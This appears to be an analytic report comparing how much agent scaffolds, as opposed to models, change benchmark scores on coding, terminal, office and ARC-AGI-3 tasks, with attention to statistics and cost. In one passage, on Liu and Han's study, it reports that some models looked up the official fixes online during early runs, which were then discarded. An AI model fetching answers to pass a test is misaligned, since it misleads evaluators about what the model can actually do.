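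The experimenters wrote all three scaffolds for the test and kept the simplest one bare, so the comparison shows that retries and checks help when a scaffold has none. It does not show how much two finished products differ. Six of the nine possible reversals in rank between two of the three models occurred, but three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

### A jump from 19% to 73% with the same model

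*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the model GLM 5.1 on 350 repair tasks, running it in OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant. The agent solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal adapter connecting OpenClaw to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a fuller adapter. A revised version of the study, which averages three runs with each adapter, reports 19.3% and 71.2%.

The adapters differ in how the agent submits its work. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text that lists every changed line along with a few neighbouring lines and a header of line numbers. If one number is wrong or the last line break is missing, the program that applies the patch rejects it. Patches were rejected on 69.1% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software produced the patch by comparing them with the originals.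 Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

With the minimal adapter, patches applied on 30.9% of the tasks and solved 19.3%, so about 62% of the patches that applied were correct. If nearly all the patches had applied and the same share had been correct, the score would have been about 61%. On that assumption, roughly 42 of the 52 points came from putting the patches in a format the grader could apply.

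This is still a scaffold effect as defined earlier, and it would hurt a user's results just as it lowered the benchmark score. But nearly every coding scaffold already lets the model edit files, so the jump is a poor guide to the gain from switching between working scaffolds.

Zheng and colleagues tested that too by running seven scaffolds with three models, using the full adapter and three runs of each pairing. The best and worst scaffolds were 10.2 points apart with both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash. These measurements are solid because each score is based on more than 1,000 attempts.

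GenericAgent, whose designers wanted to save tokens, was the worst scaffold each time. With GLM 5.1, it cost $86 for the full set of tasks, against $389 for the top-scoring Hermes Agent. Without GenericAgent and a variant of it, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points, and the weakest of the three models still shows the largest gap.

### Three production scaffolds and their reruns

In October 2026 Liu and Han asked whether swapping one finished scaffold for another changes more than running the first one again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and reran every model with nothing changed. They split 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest, which the benchmark's annotators expected to take a programmer at least an hour, and the remaining 447. They ran four of the models on the larger group and could score 445 of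 its tasks.

Liu and Han discarded their first results and then blocked internet access. In those early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts, and the Claude models did so in 4 of 445.

The table shows what share of the 45 hardest tasks each pairing solved, averaged over one to three runs. The last column shows the largest difference between two runs of the same pairing.

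| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest gap between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% | 6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% | 4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% | 7 points |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% | 7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% | 2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% | 2 points |

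The differences between models are much larger than those between scaffolds. Each scaffold came first with two of the seven models, and there was a tie on the remaining one. Averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds were within 1.5 points of each other.

Liu and Han also counted how many individual tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. The median was 13% of the hard tasks for both reruns and scaffold swaps, and 26% for model swaps. The files that the agent edited were about as similar after a scaffold swap as after a rerun, but less similar after a model swap.

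Even if swapping scaffolds changes as many task outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold, the two scaffolds may not be equally good. In a rerun, about as many tasks improve as get worse, so the score hardly moves, but a swap could change the same number of tasks mostly in one direction. Liu and Han tested for this by checking whether tasks that only one of two scaffolds solved in the first run were again solved only by that scaffold in the second. Of 12 tasks on which a pair of scaffolds disagreed in both runs, five were solved by the same scaffold both times and seven by a different one each time, about what chance would produce.

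### What 45 tasks and 445 tasks can detect

Only the tasks on which two runs disagree help to show which scaffold is better, and the hard set has about six of them. If the two scaffolds were equally good, all six would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, just below the usual 5% threshold. With only five disagreements the figure is 6%, so even a unanimous result would not be significant. This is why a comparison on 45 tasks often misses a real difference, and why no difference, however large, reaches the 80% detection rate that researchers normally aim for.

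The larger set allows 12comparisons, across four models and three pairs of scaffolds. It is large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. In eight comparisons, the whole 90% uncertainty interval lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the interval excluded a difference of more than 2 points. Comparisons on a single model could still have missed a real advantage of 2 or 3 points.

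A significant result from one run can also be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another on the larger set in the first run. When Liu and Han repeated the experiment, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### The pairings that did differ

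With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, probably because of a small difference in how it handles long responses. Each scaffold limits the length of a single response. When the model hit that limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, while OpenCode ended the attempt. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran the affected tasks twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain just short of statistical significance.

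OpenCode did best with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the 45 hard tasks, the model solved 27 in each of two OpenCode runs, and 21 and 20 in two mini-SWE-agent runs, a lead of 14 percentage points for OpenCode. On the larger set, the same two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. The true lead is probably smaller than 14 points, because there were only 45 tasks and this was the largest difference among 21 comparisons.

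Claude Opus 5.5 did only slightly better in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, than in two others. It solved 95.1% of 391 tasks in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Liu and Han also ran the slightly older Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, without the command line, and with a release from a year earlier. Each result was within one task of the normal runs on the hard set. The model could evidently do the same work with the remaining tools.

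### Private code, a repaired benchmark and 35 releases

All of these tasks are public, so models may have seen some of the solutions in training. To avoid this, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used private tasks built from four of Arjmandi's company's codebases and contest problems published after the models' training data ended. It compared each vendor's own scaffold with deepagents, which works with models from any vendor, on 80 tasks, running each twice.

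| Model | Vendor's scaffold | deepagents | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |

The average for Opus combines two opposite effects. On the company's code, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind, and on the contest problems it was 23.7 points ahead. These effects almost cancel in the average because there were 61 company tasks and only 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and there were few contest problems, so the difference needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

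His result for Opus also depends on how he scored attempts that ran out of time. Every attempt had a limit of 20 minutes, which deepagents reached in 32 of 160 attempts and Anthropic's scaffold reached in one. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 passed. If he had counted all 32 as failures, as he originally planned, deepagents would have scored about 43%, more than 5 points behind Anthropic's scaffold.

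Dan and colleagues ran a larger comparison on their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. They tested three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a scaffold called Pi. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart with GLM-5.3, 1.7 with Kimi K3, and 7.5 with Inkling, the weakest of the three models.

They then divided the variance in outcomes by source. The choice of task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.4%. Most of the rest was variation between attempts. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for differences between scaffolds. But even on the 51 hardest tasks, where there was more room, GLM-5.3 solved 43, 44 and 44 in the three scaffolds.

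In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a scaffold for Alibaba's Qwen models, using the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They found no significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to compare one release with the next, but steady improvement over 35 releases would have been easier to see.

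Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs and to cost more. Changes to the code that manages the context or communicates with the model were the most likely to lower performance, and users who noticed a drop usually blamed the model. The project's automated tests missed every example that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented, because the tests check whether the scaffold's code runs correctly, not how well the agent works.

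### The same repair at several times the price

Scaffolds can differ much more in cost than in success. For GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much per attempt as OpenCode without detectably improving success. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

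The cost depends on the standing instructions and tool descriptions a scaffold sends with every call to the model, the history it resends, which grows with every step, and the number of steps it takes. The instructions and tool descriptions total 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold with short instructions can still use more tokens than the others if it takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because it needed 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

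Vats and Golev (2026) report a much larger gap in token use in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, which included fixing bugs and building software. With the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference came close to statistical significance. But the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold.

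The factor of 40 is probably too high. Vats and Golev took the token counts from the scaffolds' own reports, which include re-sent text for OpenCode but give only an unexplained total for Goose. With the Qwen model, Goose's total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, less than the instructions and history that an agent would normally send each turn, so it probably omits most of the re-sent text.

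Arjmandi made an error of this kind and corrected it. His software counted stored text twice for one scaffold, because some vendors include it in their input totals and others don't. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. The comparison with Anthropic's scaffold is still uncertain, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without a usage record. Depending on which scaffold those runs belonged to, the true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3.

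Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold's effect on token use also depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

### Models tuned to one scaffold, and models short of memory

Training has tied other models to one scaffold, as it did DeepSWE-preview, described earlier. Thangarajah (2026), in *DCAS*, points out that researchers who fine-tune open models for programming rely almost entirely on records of agents working in one scaffold, OpenHands. He built software that can connect any model to any command-line scaffold, and used it to run these fine-tuned models in other scaffolds. They did much worse there, losing as much as 29 points according to Liu and Han's summary. Before fine-tuning, the same models' scores varied far less between scaffolds, so the fine-tuning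 had created the dependence.

A large scaffold effect can therefore result from how the model was trained. Thangarajah reduced the model's dependence on its scaffold by training it on a small set of records that included explicit planning. The records all came from one scaffold, but the model also improved in the others.

The scaffold also matters more when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold that managed the agent's context differently. With a window of 20,480 tokens, one configuration solved 43 of 169 tasks and the other solved 72. With a wide window, the two gave similar results on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Claude Code's standing instructions alone would fill about four fifths of the smaller window, leaving little room for the task itself.

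For small models, the choice of scaffold also affects which bugs get fixed. *Pairing Matters* (2026) covers six scaffolds paired with three lightweight models. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one scaffold, but only five in all six. GLM-4.7-F solved 62 in at least one and 15 in all six. Rerunning a single scaffold would also produce some of this variation, because an agent often fails a task it has solved before.

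### Why the studies disagree

The next table sets the largest scaffold effect in each study beside its largest model effect, both in points.

| Study | Largest gap between scaffolds, same model | Largest gap between models, same scaffold | How the researchers chose the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 13 | 5 | Close together on a leaderboard |
| Zheng and colleagues | 24 | 33 | Three models of different strength |
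| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 14 | 60 | Small open models up to a frontier model |
| Dan and colleagues | 8 | 13 | Three strong open-weight models |
| Vats and Golev | 8 | 10 | Two recent models |

As in the earlier comparison, the scaffold mattered more than the model only where the researchers had chosen similar models. A buyer choosing among models of nearly equal strength may well gain more by comparing scaffolds, while someone with a model two generations old would gain far more by replacing it.

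The scaffold effect ranges from about 1 point to more than 50, and the choice of models cannot explain this range. The largest effects come from comparisons in which one scaffold lacked something essential. The model had to write patches by hand, the scaffold was not meant for code, or the context window was too small for the history. Mature coding scaffolds all let the model read files, edit them and run tests. Once a scaffold does these things well, most further features make little measurable difference on these benchmarks. The remaining differences of 8 points or more mostly involve weaker models, models trained for a different scaffold, or a specific fault such as OpenCode's handling of long responses.

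Chance and selection widen the range further. Most leaderboard comparisons rest on one run of each system, and people tend to quote the largest gap. With six or seven scaffolds in a test, the gap between the best and worst will look large even if most are nearly equal.

On bugs of this size, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent, which gives it little more than a command line, as in a full commercial product. Using mini-SWE-agent to avoid that product's permission rules and other protections would lower the score by perhaps 2 points.

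## General assistant and terminal tasks: whether stronger models need their scaffolds less

Claude Opus 5.5 repaired code almost as well in a bare scaffold as in a full commercial one, so strong models may need their scaffolds less. But Opus 5.5 solved over 90% of the larger set of tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold had little room to improve the results. Web research, professional work with office files and difficult command-line jobs would be a fairer test because good models still often fail at them.

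### Starace's failed prediction on GAIA

GAIA is a set of 466 questions that require general assistants to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 public questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts per question. One scaffold was the plain ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out each part, and a rater reviews progress. In the plan-first scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

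Starace pre-registered the experiment, publishing his predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, which stops a researcher from picking a hypothesis to fit the results. He predicted that the gap between the best and worst scaffolds would be smaller for three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) than for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Model | Gap on Level 1 (easier) | Gap on Level 2 (harder) |
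|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

On Level 1, the Claude models fit the prediction exactly. On Level 2, Opus gets 56% correct in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the largest gap of all. A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models. But Opus gained more from the two planning scaffolds than most other models did, so Starace rejected his prediction.

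The 28-point figure comes from what he calls the robust slice of the data, which leaves out runs that failed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code the testing software could not read. These failures mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds on Level 2. Counting them as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap to 14 points. Leaving them out is reasonable, because the fault had nothing to do with how well the scaffold worked, but it assumes that the lost runs would have succeeded about as often as the others. The errors arose when the model fetched web pages, so the lost runs may have involved harder questions than average, in which case the true gap is below 28.

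The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The search tool used each provider's own search service where one existed. Opus may therefore have gained from Anthropic's search service rather than from planning. That would also explain why the benefit of the planner-actor-rater scaffold was clear only for Anthropic's models. The two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, improved Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar factors, 3.3 and 3.6.

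Starace planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off to control costs. A scaffold that asks for a written plan may recover some of the performance lost without reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

A large gap can also mean that one scaffold lowers a model's score. Haiku answered only 23% of Level 1 questions correctly with the plan-first scaffold, far below its scores with the other two. Haiku was apparently too weak to use that scaffold, whereas Opus did poorly only with the simplest one.

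The rejection of the prediction depends heavily on Opus. On Level 2, the average gap is 17 points for the three frontier models and 24 for the other two, which is the direction Starace predicted. The experiment shows that a strong model can still depend on its scaffold, but five models from three companies are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

### How to divide the credit on Terminal-Bench 2.0

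Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent must complete through a command line, such as configuring a system or repairing a program. Developers submit agents to a public leaderboard, and the benchmark's team runs models in a common scaffold, Terminus 2. *How good is your harness?*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimates how much of the variation in these agents' scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. It concludes that picking the best scaffold raises scores about as much as picking the best model.

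The simplest statistical model for this purpose gives every model, scaffold and task one number:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + φ − δ

Here p is the chance that the agent solves the task, θ is the model's ability, φ is the scaffold's contribution and δ is the task's difficulty. The fitting procedure finds the values of θ, φ and δ that best match the recorded successes and failures. It can also compare scaffolds that never ran the same model. If one model ran in scaffolds A and B, and another ran in B and C, the procedure can compare A and C through B.

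That link works only if a scaffold helps every model equally. *How good is your harness?* itself finds that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others. The records are also sparse. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits ability on the same benchmark into a model part and a scaffold part. It counts 38 models but only 112 model-scaffold pairings, or about three scaffolds per model, typically including Terminus 2.

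The missing pairings are also not random, because companies usually enter their own models in their own scaffolds. If Codex appears mainly with OpenAI's models, a high estimate for Codex could mean that it is a good scaffold in general or that it suits those models especially well. Distinguishing between the two would require results for Codex running other companies' models.

The gain from choosing the best scaffold or model also depends on the alternatives. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automated search to design scaffolds for this benchmark. With Claude Haiku 4.5, its scaffold solved 37.6% of tasks, compared with 29.8% for mini-SWE-agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, a scaffold from the search solved 76.4%. Someone using Haiku in mini-SWE-agent would therefore gain about 8 percentage points from the better scaffold and then about 39 from the better model.

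Among the leading entries, the choice of scaffold and the choice of model seem to affect scores about equally. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. In Claude Code, Fable 5 was 4.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

Chance further inflates the apparent value of the best scaffold. If 20 scaffolds are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, the highest estimate will be about 7 points too high on average. Noise also inflates the estimate for the best model, but this matters less when the models truly differ by 40 points.

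Some of the scaffold effect comes from time limits. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Epoch AI warns that some scaffolds on the leaderboard also change how much the model reasons, which outside evaluators can't correct for. Anthropic found that scores rise when the test machine has more resources to spare, even with the same model and scaffold.

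The ICML result is therefore useful to someone choosing among strong entries on this leaderboard, under its time limits. It doesn't show that scaffolds and models contribute equally in general. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, models mattered far more than scaffolds. But their similar additive statistical model has the same weakness, because they ran each company's scaffold only with that company's models.

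### Professional work that models still fail

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on 152 public tasks taken from experts' work, such as preparing financial workbooks or planning the path of a cutting machine. Many require the agent to operate desktop software. With GPT-5.5, five scaffolds fully completed between 19.1% and 24.0% of the tasks, a spread of 4.9 points. With the OpenClaw scaffold, fourteen models completed between 4.3% and 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. Liu and Han point out that these were mostly single runs. Since 4.9 points is only about seven tasks, much of the difference between scaffolds could be chance.

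One of the five scaffolds was ALE-Claw, a simplified version of OpenClaw without long-term memory or personal settings. It completed 23.0% of the tasks, compared with 21.1% for OpenClaw, so GPT-5.5 evidently did not need the removed features.

The older GPT-5.4 was much more sensitive to the scaffold. It completed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw, almost as many as GPT-5.5, but only 7.2% in Codex, where GPT-5.5 completed 24.0%. In Codex, GPT-5.4 used about an eighth as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so it may have stopped too soon. GPT-5.5 therefore looks only slightly better than GPT-5.4 when both are tested in OpenClaw, but more than three times as good in Codex.

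The choice of scaffold made almost no difference to quality in *BankerToolBench*. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 investment banking tasks that took human bankers five hours on average. They ran two models three times in each of three open-source scaffolds, OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose. Across the scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9% and 53.2%, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5% and 56.7%. Both models failed nearly half of the grading criteria, so a better scaffold had plenty of room to help. However, GPT-5.2 took 81% longer in OpenHands than in OpenCode.

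These three scaffolds have much the same basic abilities, which a less complete scaffold may lack. *MBABench* (2026) compared models on financial spreadsheets in an in-house scaffold and in commercial products. The leading models scored about the same in the in-house scaffold but differed more in the commercial products, where the best agents also did much better. A weak scaffold can limit strong models to similar scores, and the strongest model then has the most to gain from a better scaffold.

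On longer projects, the scaffold may matter mainly for reliability. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 AI research tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting version, and 1 was the top of the scale. When models shared the Claude Code scaffold, the gap between the best and worst was 0.237 on the average of three runs but only 0.122 on the best of three. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but did so less consistently.

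The researchers then ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in their makers' scaffolds. Results varied less from run to run, but the best scores and the models' ranking hardly changed. That stability would help a user who runs an agent once much more than one who can run it three times and test the results.

### Where weaker models lose more

The best evidence that weaker models are more sensitive comes from *Harness-Bench*, which ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general office and software tasks, once each. For every model, its researchers calculated the average score and how widely the scores varied between scaffolds. Models with higher averages varied less, with a rank correlation of −0.76. (A value of −1 would mean that the order of the models by average was exactly the reverse of their order by variation.)

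Part of this correlation comes from how the researchers measured strength. One very low score both lowers a model's average and increases its variation. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, which gave it the lowest average of all ten models. It ranked below Gemma-4-31B despite beating it in most scaffolds. Measuring strength by each model's median score avoids most of this problem. The correlation calculated from the published scores is then about −0.60, just short of statistical significance with ten models.

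The pattern also depends on how success is measured. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, had one of the smaller variations in average score, which gives partial credit. But the share of tasks it completed in full still differed by 9.1 points between scaffolds, compared with 13.5 points for each of the GLM models. A strong model may complete most of a task in any scaffold but miss a final requirement in some of them.

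*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalyzes coding results from the financial software company Ramp, which ran agents in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. It avoids the problem with averages by comparing each model's change in score with its place on an independent index of intelligence. Switching to the generic scaffold raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 3.4 points and lowered Claude Fable 5.2's by 0.4, while GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, lost 9.8.

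Across 13 models, intelligence explained about 30% of the variation in these changes, with a p-value of 0.051. If there were no real relationship, a trend at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost only 0.8, although the two are nearly equal in intelligence. The two strongest models in the published examples both come from Anthropic, so the trend may partly reflect how Anthropic trains its models.

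### Where strong models lose more

In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that changing the scaffold could greatly lower a strong model's score on 67 multilingual office tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, a gap of 0.225, while the weaker GLM-5.1 varied by 0.009 across four scaffolds. But GPT-5.5, another strong model, varied by 0.043. The older Claude Opus 4.7 also did worst in Codex, so the large gaps may reflect a poor fit between Claude models and OpenAI's scaffold.

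Each of those scores is the best of three full runs, which hides some of the variation between runs. When the researchers instead took the best of three attempts at each task, the gap for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.141, so some of the scaffold's benefit came from making the model more consistent, as in the long research projects.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this more broadly and with newer models. It compares five models in the same four scaffolds on three benchmarks: TUA-Bench, which covers general terminal tasks; ALE-CLI, a command-line version of Agents' Last Exam; and 63 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows the gap, in points, between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds.

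| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 10 | 6 |

On TUA-Bench, Claude and GPT had the smallest gaps between scaffolds, as one would expect if strong models needed less help. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude had the largest gap. It solved 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, a much simpler scaffold. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands. DeepSeek's small gap on these tasks means little, because it solved at most six of them in any scaffold.

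The records of these runs suggest why a model's strength alone is a poor guide to how much it needs its scaffold. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run, which happened 34 times across two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on most commands, so it had less need for a scaffold that did so. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failed action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeated an edit command without the text to insert. Another scaffold, openJiuwen, worked better for Kimi on all three benchmarks.

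A model needs less from its scaffold when it has learned to do the scaffold's job itself. Stronger models often have, but two equally capable models may have learned different habits. The evidence only partly supports the claim that stronger models need their scaffolds less. Weaker models are more likely to fail badly in an unsuitable scaffold, and the strongest models lose little on tasks they can nearly always do. On hard tasks, though, a strong model can still lose a quarter of its possible score in the wrong scaffold. I don't expect this dependence to disappear just because models improve, as people will keep giving them harder work.

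### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would need to separate a model's strength from its maker. Experimenters could run three successive models from each of at least three companies in the same scaffolds. They would start with a scaffold that has a full set of tools but no planning, checks or summaries of long histories, then add these features one at a time. Tools, time limits and reasoning settings would stay the same throughout. They would also test each company's models separately in its own product, to measure how well a model fits the scaffold its maker designed.

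The tasks should be private and vary widely in difficulty, so that weak models solve some and strong models fail some. The experimenters could then fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + m + sR + kRC

where a describes the task and m the model. R is 1 for the full scaffold and 0 for the plain one, and C is the model's capability on a separate set of tasks, measured relative to the average. The number s is the benefit of the full scaffold to an average model, and k is how that benefit changes with capability. If k is clearly negative, stronger models need their scaffolds less.

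The logarithm matters because percentage points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. A model that goes from 50% to 68% and one that goes from 90% to 95% both roughly double their odds of success. The stronger model gains far less in percentage points, but the two gains are about equal in this equation.

Wang and colleagues took a similar approach to medical tasks, dividing the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction and reruns. But their models were all mid-sized, so the study cannot show what happens as models become much stronger.

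The main obstacle to testing whether stronger models need their scaffolds less is the number of tasks required. Liu and Han's 445 coding tasks were just enough to reliably detect a 5-point difference between two scaffolds. Detecting a 5-point change in that difference from one model to another takes roughly twice as many tasks, or about 900 for a single pair of models. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's scaffold. At those prices, running it once on 900 tasks in each scaffold would cost about $22,000.

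## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months

Strong models do about equally well in any competent scaffold on ordinary programming tasks, but on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, one model scored 63% in one scaffold and 99% in another. No frontier model reached 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and by early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. Models and scaffolds both improved in those six months, and popular accounts often compared scores from different scaffolds or different sets of games.

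### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built the benchmark to test how well a system copes with something new. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to get there. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

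Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it without any training. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and anyone can play them. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet and keeps the other 55 fully private for a competition.

A public score is weaker evidence because developers can study the public games and adjust a scaffold until it beats them. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that beats every public game by replaying human moves. ARC Prize has also given conflicting accounts of how the sets differ in difficulty. The technical report describes the public games as much easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

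### One score worked through

The score depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* takes as its baseline h the number of moves made by the middle-ranked person among those who finished. If the agent finishes in a moves, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. (The formula in the technical report also squares the cap, which would raise it to 1.32, but *VISTA* (2026), a study that used the official scoring program, gives the version above.) Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels.

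| Level | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game's score is 4.90 / 15, or 32.7%. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, but that share is 10/15 here, so the limit has no effect. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

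This agent finished four levels out of five and got about a third of the credit, so a benchmark score of 30% does not mean that an agent beat 30% of the games. Because the formula squares efficiency, an agent that needs twice as many moves as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can think for an hour or run a thousand lines of its own code between moves without losing credit.

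Soon after the launch, ARC Prize made the scoring more lenient by changing the baseline, which had been the second-best human player, and the cap, which had been 1.0. The earliest scores may therefore not be strictly comparable with later ones, although the change has little effect on the scores of models that finish almost nothing.

### Scores below 1%, and one of 97%

The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50% on the semi-private games. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the same set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models' play to find what went wrong.

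The models usually noticed what a single action did but failed to turn it into a rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. In another game, it finished the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then applied that theory to the second and got stuck. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often named the right idea and then dropped it, comparing the same game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong in turn.

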